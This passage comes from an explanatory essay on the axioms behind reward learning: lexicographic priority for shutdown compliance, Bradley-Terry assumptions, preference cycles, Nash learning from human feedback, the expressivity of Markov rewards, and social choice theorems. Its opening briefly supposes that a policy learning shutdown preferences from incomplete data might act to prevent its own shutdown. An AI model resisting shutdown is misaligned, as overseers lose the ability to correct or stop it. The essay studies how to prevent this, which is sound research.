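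$$[\,1 \text{ if the policy complies with the shutdown instruction, otherwise } 0;\ \ \text{value of the task}\,]$$

The policy compares the first numbers, and compares the second only if the first are equal. It never accepts less compliance to get better results, but it still does its tasks well when two options comply equally.

They argue that the first number should be built in and that only the value of the task should be learned from people's comparisons. A person's preference about shutdown depends on whether she has just asked for it. If the data leave out what she asked for, the model will learn whichever preference was more common, and the policy may then act to prevent or cause its own shutdown.

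Their argument shows that no finite bonus works for every number of tasks. If a developer can bound what the policy could gain by disobeying, a bonus above that bound produces the same behaviour without violating continuity. The lexicographic version is useful when nobody knows such a bound.

Benavoli and colleagues recognise that strict priorities work badly under uncertainty. A robot whose first rule is "do not kill" might refuse to drive to get coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They consider shutdown easier, since the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. But in their model the policy directly determines whether it shuts down. A real policy may affect only the probability that a later shutdown succeeds. If the policy gave that probability absolute priority, it would put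 any amount of effort into raising it from 99.99% to 99.999% before starting on the task, much as the traveller pays for ever smaller reductions in her risk of Amsterdam.

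## What does a single reward score already assume about preferences?

Even if obedience to shutdown instructions is built in, the value of the task still has to be learned from people's comparisons. Developers usually do this by fitting a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts choices from score differences. By choosing this formula, they assume several axioms before collecting any data.

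### What the formula builds in

The formula gives a probability for every pair of responses, so it assumes that every pair is comparable. The order in which the responses appear doesn't affect the probabilities, so if A beats B 75% of the time, B beats A 25% of the time.

Its most demanding assumption is about chains of comparisons. The logarithm of the odds that A beats B equals the difference between their scores, so log-odds add up:

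$$\log \text{odds}(A \text{ over } C) = \log \text{odds}(A \text{ over } B) + \log \text{odds}(B \text{ over } C)$$

If annotators prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they must therefore prefer A to C by 6 to 1. This goes well beyond ordinary transitivity. Theorists distinguish several grades of *stochastic transitivity*, which is transitivity for choice probabilities. With 75% for A over B and 67% for B over C, they require the following:

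| Condition | How often A must beat C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least 67%, the smaller of the two |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 75%, the larger of the two |
| Bradley-Terry | Exactly 86%, which is 6 to 1 |

The traveller with a preferential gap between Bangkok and Lisbon violates the strong condition if she picks at random whenever she has a gap. She chooses Lisbon with a voucher over plain Lisbon every time, and plain Lisbon over Bangkok half the time. The strong condition then requires her to choose Lisbon with a voucher over Bangkok every time, but she does so only half the time because she has a gap between those two options as well.

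The Bradley-Terry formula extends to menus of more than two responses if the chance of choosing each response is proportional to e raised to its score. Choices then satisfy the *choice axiom* of the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the ratio between the chances of choosing A and B does not depend on the other options. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026) prove the converse in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*: if choices among three or more options obey Luce's axiom, pairwise choices must follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

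The standard counterexample to Luce's axiom is a commuter who drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. The axiom implies that she will now use each of the three a third of the time, and so drive less than before. More plausibly, she will keep driving half the time and divide her other trips between the buses.

The same thing can happen with AI responses. Suppose annotators are evenly split between a cautious answer and a bold one, and a developer adds a reworded copy of the bold answer. When asked for the best of the three, annotators choose the cautious answer half the time and each bold answer a quarter of the time. A model fitted to these choices predicts that annotators will prefer the cautious answer to either bold one 67% of the time, but the true figure is 50%.

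### What a predicted 50% can mean

A predicted 50%, like an even split in the data, can reflect indifference, preferential gaps or firm disagreement. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret a predicted probability as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one response. In one of their examples, an indifferent person counts as half a vote for each side. A group in which everyone is indifferent then produces the same 50% as an evenly divided group.

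A divided group also breaks the rule that log-odds add up, even if each member follows it. Suppose half the annotators score A three points above B and the other half score it three points below. The developer then improves A so that everyone's score for it rises by one point. The improved version beats the original 73% of the time. Since the original tied with B across the whole group, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the improved version will also beat B 73% of the time. But it beats B 98% of the time in one half of the group and 12% in the other, which averages 55%.

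In the pooled data, a divided group looks much like one person with a preferential gap. The difference matters for the policy because either response will do when people are indifferent, whereas half of a divided group will get a response they firmly consider worse.

### Score differences are not utilities

A score difference measures how reliably annotators pick one response over another, which may have little to do with how much the difference between them matters. Annotators may almost always prefer a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, though the mistake hardly matters. They may also split almost evenly between two medical answers because few of them can spot the dangerous error in one. The spelling mistake then changes the score more than the medical error does.

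A common justification for the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that each response has a fixed utility for the annotator, plus random noise at the moment of choice. If the noise has a certain distribution, this gives exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Even then, the scores measure utility relative to the noise, so the same difference in utility produces a larger difference in score when the responses are easier to judge.

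Training nevertheless averages the scores as if they were von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, although nobody asked the annotators about gambles. The result can depend on an arbitrary choice of curve. Suppose annotators prefer a middling response to a weak one 99% of the time, and a strong response to the middling one 75% of the time. A safe policy always gives the middling response. A risky policy gives the strong one 79% of the time and the weak one otherwise. Besides the Bradley-Terry formula, we can use a model based on the normal distribution, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone:

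| | Bradley-Terry | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Middling above weak | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| Strong above middling | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| Safe policy, average above weak | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| Risky policy, average above weak | 4.50 | 2.37 |

Both models fit the two observed percentages exactly and make nearly the same prediction for the third pair, that the strong response beats the weak one 99.7% or 99.9% of the time. But the first model favours the safe policy and the second favours the risky one.

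Maximising the average score can also conflict with maximising the chance of winning comparisons, even when the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right. In an example from Munos and colleagues, a weak response has a score of 0, a middling one log 2 and a strong one log 9. Suppose a policy that gives the strong response must give the weak one twice as often, for instance because a heavy penalty keeps it close to its starting point. A mixture of just these two responses averages 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the middling response. But the middling response beats the mixture in 50 of 99 comparisons. The two goals therefore select different policies, and the annotators' comparisons don't show which policy they would want.

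### A cycle that no score can fit

Return to the annotators who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time. The odds are 2 to 1 in each comparison, so the three log-odds add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. For any scores, however, the three differences add up to zero:

$$[\,r(A) - r(B)\,] + [\,r(B) - r(C)\,] + [\,r(C) - r(A)\,] = 0$$

If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model's average penalty per comparison is log 2, or 0.693. A model that predicted the true probabilities would have a penalty of 0.637. The difference is

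$$\tfrac{2}{3}\log\frac{2/3}{1/2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\log\frac{1/3}{1/2} \approx 0.057$$

in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. This is only 8% of the total penalty, but the model has learned nothing about these responses. It guesses the annotators' picks correctly half the time, when two thirds was possible. The annotators needn't be irrational for this to happen, since Munos and colleagues show that three people with consistent rankings can produce exactly this cycle between them.

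The same preferences can produce different scores if the mix of responses in the data changes. Suppose C appears twice as often as A or B, so that annotators compare A with C and B with C twice as often as they compare A with B. This helps B, which usually beats C, and hurts A, which usually loses to C. The best-fitting scores now put B about 0.34 above A and predict that B wins 58% of its comparisons with A, although annotators prefer A to B by two to one.

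Munos and colleagues prove that, in general, the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses in the data, so when the formula does not fit perfectly, the scores depend on which responses the developer collected. Luce's axiom makes other options irrelevant to the comparison of A and B within the formula, but those options still affect the fitted scores. A developer who collects new data from a newly trained policy may therefore get different scores for old responses, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

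### Finer representations make more cycles visible

A reward model first converts a response into a list of numbers, called its representation, and then computes a score from that list. If two responses have the same representation, they get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this to split a reward model's excess loss, which is its average penalty beyond that of a model that knows the true probabilities:

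$$\text{excess loss} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \tilde{p})\,] + \mathbb{E}\,[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde{p} \,\|\, \hat{p})\,]$$

Here p is the true probability that annotators prefer one response to another, p̃ is the average of p over all pairs with the same representation, and p̂ is the probability predicted from the scores. Each D_KL term is the extra penalty for predicting its second probability when its first is correct. The first term, the *embedding loss*, is the information lost in the representation. The second, the *agreement cost*, comes from preferences that no score can fit, such as cycles, and from any failure to find the best score.

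The cycle shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose the representation does not distinguish A from C. One of them beats B two thirds of the time and the other a third of the time, which averages to one half. Equal scores fit these averages exactly, so the whole excess loss of 0.057 is embedding loss. If the representation separates all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but the scores must now fit the cycle itself, so the same 0.057 becomes agreement cost.

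Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound for each term. As the representation gets finer while keeping its earlier distinctions, the bound on the embedding loss never rises and the bound on the agreement cost never falls. They tested this on joke ratings from Jester, people's rankings of types of sushi, and human judgments of chatbot dialogues from MT-Bench. At each resolution, they grouped items that looked alike and fitted one score per group. On all three data sets, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the resolution increased, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate resolution.

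Dong and colleagues conclude that the richest representation can be a bad choice. However, a model with a finer representation can always copy the scores of a coarser model, so the lowest achievable total never rises as the representation gets finer. In the cycle, it stayed at 0.057. Where the measured total rose again, the high-resolution scores were probably not the best available. The same pattern appeared with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In that case, they averaged one fixed policy's implied scores within each group and did not refit them. A rising total therefore suggests a problem with how developers fit scores. A single score cannot remove the loss due to cycles, whatever the resolution.

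### Models that can represent cycles

The simplest way to represent a preference cycle is to show a language model both responses and have it output the probability that one is preferred to the other. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out that the prediction may change when the responses swap places, and that comparing every pair among K responses takes on the order of K² evaluations, while a reward model needs K.

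Their *general preference model* avoids both problems by giving each response a list of numbers instead of one score. With two numbers per response, the log-odds that A beats B are

$$s(A \text{ over } B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1$$

Swapping the responses only changes the sign. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. We can reproduce the cycle by drawing the three responses as arrows of length 0.9, at angles of 120 degrees to one another. Each beats the next with log-odds of about log 2, or 0.69. With more numbers per response, the model sums several such terms and can represent any pattern of log-odds among a finite set of responses.

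Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four sets of cyclic preferences, where it predicted every comparison correctly and a Bradley-Terry model got between 50% and 63% right. They built these cycles from responses rated separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The test shows that the model can learn cycles, but not how often annotators produce them.

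On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the general preference model scored 82.3% and the single-score model 74.9% when both were built on a language model with 2 billion parameters. With 8 billion parameters, the gap was smaller, at 91.9% against 90.6%. Some of this gain may come from the extra flexibility of giving each response several numbers, rather than from the ability to represent cyclic preferences.

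The benefits for the trained policy are less clear. After three rounds of training with the 8-billion-parameter models and Zhang and colleagues' own algorithm, the policy trained on general preferences won 41.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and the one trained on Bradley-Terry scores won 38.6%. But the general-preference policy's responses were much longer, averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969. After a correction for length, its win rate was slightly lower, at 39.0% against 40.4%.

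### Optimising without a score

Without a single score, "the best response" may not exist, because in a cycle every response loses to another. Munos and colleagues therefore look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

This is a *Nash equilibrium* of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to produce the preferred response. In the cycle, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C each a third of the time and wins exactly half of its comparisons against any opponent.

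The Nash equilibrium is also less sensitive to small changes in the data. Suppose annotators prefer C to A 66% of the time instead of two thirds. The Bradley-Terry model now gives A a slightly higher score than B and C, so a policy that only maximises the score always gives A. If the preference for A over B weakens instead, the policy always gives B. The equilibrium stays close to an even mixture in both cases. Munos and colleagues consider such a mixture better suited to a population with diverse preferences. However, each user gets a response at random, and the method still averages over chances. Because it averages wins instead of the scores used in standard training, a small improvement counts as much as a vital one if people notice them equally often.

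Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a score, because the opponent changes as the policy improves. A policy trained only to beat its latest version may cycle from A to C to B and back to A. Many methods for such games guarantee only that the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, and Zhang and colleagues prove such a guarantee for their algorithm. To use that average, a developer would have to store many old versions of a large model.

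Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead trains the policy against a blend of itself and the starting model. The game also penalises both players for moving away from the starting model, which ensures a single equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy approaches this equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every response, not neural networks.

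"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" reports that one version of Nash-MD beat standard RLHF in 60% of text summarisation comparisons, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The paper cautions that this is not a fair comparison of the methods, because the preference model used for Nash-MD and the reward model used for RLHF may differ in quality.

Progress is also harder to measure. A rising average score shows that the policy is improving by the reward model's standard, but even a bad policy wins half its comparisons against itself. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses the *duality gap*, which is zero only at the equilibrium, but computing it requires finding the strongest possible opponent. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) replaces the simultaneous game with repeated revision, where each new response is sampled in a way that favours those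 people prefer to the current one. In the symmetric cycle, such a process keeps moving between the three responses and spends equal time on each.

### Weaker axioms that still lead to a score

Cousins and colleagues take a different approach. They object that classical axioms do not describe how people actually compare options, and they start from weaker ones:

- *Complementarity*: the order in which the options appear does not matter.
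- *Weak transitivity*: the probability of choosing A over C is a continuous function of the probabilities for A over B and B over C. This is not the weak stochastic transitivity in the table above.
- *Codomain span*: for any option and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some other option gives that probability.

Their theorem shows that the three axioms together imply a single underlying utility, although they stress that weak transitivity alone does not assume one. Each option must have a score, and the probability of choosing A over B must be an increasing function of A's score minus B's. The axioms don't fix the curve's shape, so they allow both the Bradley-Terry curve and the normal one, but they exclude our cycle.

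Cycles are ruled out because the curve rises, not because each option gets a single number. If the curve can go up and down, we can give A, B and C the numbers 0, 1 and 3 and stipulate that an option wins two thirds of the time when its lead is −1, −2 or 3. This reproduces the cycle, but the numbers are then only labels, and maximising them would make no sense.

Cousins and colleagues give a more realistic account of how people arrive at a score. Two further axioms, which they expect to hold only in some settings, restrict how the features of an option interact. The model then learns a separate rule for each feature, adjusts that rule for a few other features if needed, and adds up the results. They tested it on people's choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney, fitting a separate model to each of 15 participants in one study and 40 in another. Its average accuracy was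 90% in both studies, about the same as logistic regression (90% and 89%), which gives each feature a fixed weight.

The model was barely more accurate, but it revealed rules that fixed weights cannot express. For one participant, whether a patient had dependents mattered far more than how many, and the years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Because the result is still a single score, it is as easy to optimise as a standard reward model. But the method needs a short list of features describing each option, which is available for kidney patients but not for most language model responses.

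## When can preferences over whole courses of action be written as step-by-step rewards?

A reward model for language models usually scores a finished response. When an agent acts over many steps, developers typically give it a reward for each step and train it to collect the largest total. According to Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of such rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which conditions preferences must meet for this to be true.

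The theory concerns preferences over *histories*, which are finite sequences of steps, each consisting of an observation and an action, and over lotteries on histories. If these preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, every history h has a utility u(h). We could then define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far, but computing that reward could require a complete record of the past. Standard reinforcement learning uses *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current step, and representing the preferences with such rewards requires a further axiom.

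### The fifth axiom

Write t·A for the lottery A with step t added at the start. *Temporal γ-indifference* requires that each step t has a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

$$p\,(t\cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \ \sim\ p\,(t\cdot B) + (1-p)\,A, \qquad \text{where } p = \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}$$

Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t). Suppose a traveller values a day in Bangkok at 3 and a day in Amsterdam at 1, and a first day in Cardiff has a discount of 0.5. She must then be indifferent between two lotteries. One gives her Cardiff followed by Bangkok with probability 2/3, and otherwise just Amsterdam. The other gives her Cardiff followed by Amsterdam with probability 2/3, and otherwise just Bangkok.

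To derive rewards from the axiom, let A be a history h and let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. Let r(t) be the utility of step t alone. Taking expected utilities on both sides and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

If a day in Cardiff is worth 4, Cardiff followed by Bangkok is worth 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5. Applying the formula again to the rest of the history turns any utility into a sum of discounted rewards:

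$$u(t_1 t_2 t_3) = r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3)$$

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences can be written as step-by-step rewards if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference. The preferences also determine the discount. If the discount is always 1, the rewards add up, and if it is 0 at some step, everything after that step is irrelevant.

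The new axiom is close to a more familiar condition, *memorylessness*, which says that adding the same first step to two lotteries never changes their ranking. This is the stationarity condition from the example about daily fruit plans. If it holds, u(t·A) and u(A) represent the same preferences over A, so they can differ only in zero point and scale. That means u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A) for some positive γ(t). Temporal γ-indifference also requires γ(t) to be at most 1 and allows it to be 0. This derivation relies on the uniqueness of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, so the additive form depends on independence as well as memorylessness.

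Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had reached a similar formula from preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy. His axioms include *dynamic consistency*, which requires an agent to rank its plans the same way before and after taking the next action. He allows discounts above 1 for some steps, as long as the future is discounted in the long run.

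Pitis also shows that a single fixed discount is too restrictive. In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three paths and can jump down to a lower path but not climb up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. With a discount of 0.9, rewards chosen to fit the high path and several plans with jumps give the low path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. No other fixed discount below 1 works either.

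### A task that no such reward can express

A robot cleans a hall and then a kitchen, and can use a mop or a vacuum cleaner in each. Its developer wants it to use each tool once, in either order. This is a version of an example from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Let h be the rewards in the hall and k those in the kitchen, with subscripts for the tool. The totals are:

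| Plan | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mop, then vacuum | Yes | h_M + γk_V |
| Vacuum, then mop | Yes | h_V + γk_M |
| Mop both rooms | No | h_M + γk_M |
| Vacuum both rooms | No | h_V + γk_V |

The two acceptable totals add up to the same amount as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable totals can't both be higher than both unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the developer chooses.

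The task violates temporal γ-indifference. After mopping the hall, the developer prefers to use the vacuum cleaner in the kitchen, but after vacuuming the hall, she prefers the mop. Under the axiom, both preferences must be multiples of a single preference between the tools in the kitchen. Since discounts can't be negative, one preference can't be the reverse of the other, even if the discount depends on the tool.

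The developer can solve the problem by adding the tool used in the hall to the robot's description of its current state, so that the reward in the kitchen can depend on that tool. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that *reward machines*, which keep a limited record of past events, can express a ranking with the same pattern as the cleaning task. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts with preferences that may depend on the whole history and looks for a smaller state that preserves them.

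Another of Abel and colleagues' examples can't be written as rewards for a different reason. Suppose a developer prefers a robot that would stop for a child to an otherwise identical one that wouldn't, but no child ever enters the building. The robots produce the same histories, so they earn the same rewards. The preference violates Bowling and colleagues' assumption about policies, not one of the five axioms. Bowling and colleagues compare policies only by the histories those policies produce, and rank one policy above another if its histories are better from some length onwards. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this a natural way to connect preferences over histories with preferences over policies, but not the only one.

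Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no reward that could express them, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists. However, some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

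### Limits, priorities and the value of choosing

Other common goals are also hard to express as step-by-step rewards. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and can then choose a reward of 0 or 1. If its developer heavily penalises variation in the total, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. As in the cleaning task, the best second step depends on the first, and a running total of past rewards would again solve the problem. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that even when agents have such a running total, only some goals about the total can be written as ordinary rewards.

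A limit on average risk causes a different problem. Suppose a delivery robot must keep its chance of an accident at or below 1%, and otherwise be as fast as possible. It prefers a slow plan with a 1% risk to a fast one with a 2% risk. If we mix each plan half and half with the same riskless plan, the risks fall to 0.5% and 1%. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the robot prefers the one containing the fast plan, which violates independence.

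*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that several rewards used together can pick out any set of acceptable deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the cleaning task, one total could count uses of the mop and another uses of the vacuum cleaner, with a limit of one each. But such limits can violate independence in the same way as the limit on accidents.

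*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) keeps independence and gives up continuity. Its rewards are lists of numbers, which the agent compares in order of priority. It adds an axiom, *Safety First*, under which any lottery that might produce a particular unsafe outcome is worse than every safe lottery. If the other preferences are continuous, two numbers are enough, one for safety and one for the task. This is the sequential version of giving shutdown instructions strict priority, and it works just as badly under uncertainty.

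Many algorithms also reward an agent for choosing unpredictably, by adding an *entropy bonus*. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) points out that this violates independence. If two actions are each worth 0, a coin toss between them should also be worth 0, but with a standard setting of the bonus, the choice is worth log 2, or about 0.69. Pitis resolves the conflict by applying independence only to chance events outside the agent's control, and the bonus then represents the value of being able to choose.

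To derive the exact size of the bonus, Pitis needs an axiom that ties each action's probability to the value the agent would lose without that action. He acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. If an agent has only one action, worth 0, adding an exact copy of it raises the value to 0.69, although the agent has gained no real choice. Pitis accepts that his axioms are unsuitable for similar actions, for which Luce's choice axiom also failed in the example of the two buses.

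### What do people compare when they compare behaviour?

Even if a suitable reward exists, developers often have to infer it from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour. To do that, they need to know what people are comparing. Suppose a robot loses one point per move until it reaches a goal five moves away. One clip shows it making two moves towards the goal, and another shows it making two moves away. Three accounts of how people judge the clips give these scores:

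| Account | What it measures | Towards | Away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Total reward within the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Regret | How far the actions fall short of the best available ones | 0 | 4 |
| Bootstrapped return | Reward within the clip plus the person's estimate of future reward | −5 | −9 |

The clip in which the robot approaches the goal has lower regret and higher bootstrapped return, so it is better by both measures. The two clips have the same partial return. Regret and bootstrapped return differ when luck is involved. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, bootstrapped return includes the prize, but buying the ticket still counts as a mistake under regret. Developers usually use the chosen measure as the score in the Bradley-Terry formula.

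Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, criticise the most common assumption, which is that people compare clips of behaviour by partial return, the sum of the rewards in each clip. If a robot loses a point per move until it reaches a goal, adding two points to the reward for every move doesn't change the choices that partial return predicts between clips of equal length. But the robot now gains a point per move, so it should avoid the goal forever. The paper also describes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. People who always choose the clip with the higher partial return will prefer a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10, so their choices don't reveal whether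 the agent should take it.

To test whether regret or partial return better explains people's preferences, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game in which a van gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. After removing participants who seemed not to understand the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On comparisons held back for testing, the average prediction loss (lower is better) was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when trained on small subsets of the data. With larger subsets, both models did well.

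This is good evidence that people look beyond the end of a clip, but weak evidence for regret. Each move in the game always had the same result. In such games, regret equals the best total achievable from the start of the clip, minus the sum of the reward in the clip and the best total still achievable from its end. The experiment therefore can't show whether people were judging decisions or prospects. The volunteers had also just learned the rules, so their beliefs about the game were probably accurate.

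### When people have mistaken beliefs

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) considers people whose beliefs are wrong. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid, and mistakenly thinks that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. She prefers a clip in which it moves left. If she judges by regret, a model based on the real grid will assign reward to moving left in itself. If she judges by bootstrapped return, a model can fit her reward separately from her estimate of the future, and explain her choice by that estimate.

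Marklund and Van Roy derive this separation from two axioms. One requires that a reward function represents the person's preferences over endless histories. The other requires her to prefer one clip to another exactly when she would prefer the endless future she imagines following it. They prove that some reward function and some estimate of the future then fit all her comparisons, and that any reward function that fits in this way ranks endless histories as she does. The theorem assumes that she imagines the clip making no difference in the long run.

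They also ask what happens if the learning model assumes a different account from the one people use. With unlimited data, it recovers a reward that matches people's goals in these cases:

| People judge by | Model assumes partial return | Model assumes regret | Model assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
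| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The rows for regret assume that the learning agent knows how the environment works. A model that assumes bootstrapped return is safe when people use partial return, because it can set its estimate of future reward to zero. Marklund and Van Roy's result that partial return can be learned doesn't contradict Knox and colleagues, because it applies to endless tasks, where adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

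It is therefore safest to assume bootstrapped return, but this can require a lot of data. In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, the model needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to recover the reward with an average error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the estimates of future return then cancel out. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise between partial return and regret, in which people only need to foresee how the policy they are watching would continue, not what the best policy would do.

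Developers can also try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025) found that people followed partial return or regret closely when the interface displayed that quantity or when they had been trained to judge by it. Rewording the question helped only in some cases. The training didn't always carry over to a new task, perhaps because people were tired. Displaying the quantity requires already knowing the reward, so it is useful only as a demonstration.

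Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the accounts largely coincide when annotators compare single responses from a language model, as they usually do. The differences matter more when annotators compare unfinished work. For example, an annotator may prefer a half-finished program that passes fewer tests because she expects its design to work better in the end. A model that assumes partial return could learn from her choice that failing tests is good.

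## What should a reward model learned from many people satisfy?

A second annotator might prefer the half-finished program that passes more tests today. A reward model gives each program one score, so a developer who fits it to both annotators' choices settles their disagreement, even if she doesn't mean to. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions, offers axioms for judging how she settles it. They apply to the step from the annotators' judgments to the learned scores, which can go wrong even when every annotator is coherent.

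### How coherent people can form a cycle

Suppose three annotators rank three responses:

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Ana and Carla prefer A to B, Ana and Bob prefer B to C, and Bob and Carla prefer C to A. Each annotator's preferences are complete and transitive, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Its margins are two to one, the same as in the cycle that no single score could fit. This is the Condorcet paradox.

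Only some kinds of disagreement produce majority cycles. Suppose the responses differ only in length, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal on either side. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*, and they never produce a majority cycle. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, presents them as one way around the impossibility theorems of social choice. Ana, Bob and Carla cannot be judging by length alone, because then nobody would rank the middle-length response last, and each response is somebody's last choice.

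Cycles are harder to avoid when there are many responses that differ in many ways. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that with just three annotators, the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Such a proof has to assume that rankings vary at random, since annotators who agree produce no cycles. Dong and colleagues state the same result for a growing number of annotators, but with three responses and random rankings, the probability levels off at about 9% as annotators are added.

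### Arrow's theorem and Harsanyi's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three conditions:

- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers A to B, the group does too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B.
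- *No dictator*: there is no one whose strict preferences always prevail.

A reward model always produces a complete and transitive ranking, so every method of fitting one must break at least one of these conditions for some annotators. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the theorem to RLHF, along with Amartya Sen's theorem about rights, which says that a rule that respects unanimity can give at most one person the final say over a pair of options.

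For example, suppose Ana and Bob each have an assistant that could tell crude jokes. Ana would most like neither assistant to joke, but she would rather hear the jokes herself than let Bob enjoy them. Bob would most like Ana to hear them, then to hear them himself, and he likes silence least. If each decides about their own assistant, silence ranks above jokes for Ana, and jokes for Bob rank above silence. Both prefer jokes for Ana to jokes for Bob, so the combined ranking is a cycle.

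John Harsanyi reached a more constructive result in 1955 by including lotteries among the options. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that the group's preferences do too. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is, and prefers one whenever everyone does. The group then maximises a weighted sum of individual utilities, with no negative weights:

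$$U(L) = w_1 u_1(L) + w_2 u_2(L) + \dots + w_n u_n(L) + c$$

The group's utility for a lottery can depend only on the list of individual utilities, because the group is indifferent whenever every member is. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages each member's utility and the group's, so the group's utility for the average of two lists must be the average of its utilities for each list. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property for all mixtures. Garrabrant's married couple, who multiply their utilities, avoid Harsanyi's conclusion because their joint preferences violate independence.

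The theorem does not determine the weights. Each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so multiplying Ana's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Deciding how much her preferences count relative to Bob's requires a further judgment about fairness.

### What comparison data lack

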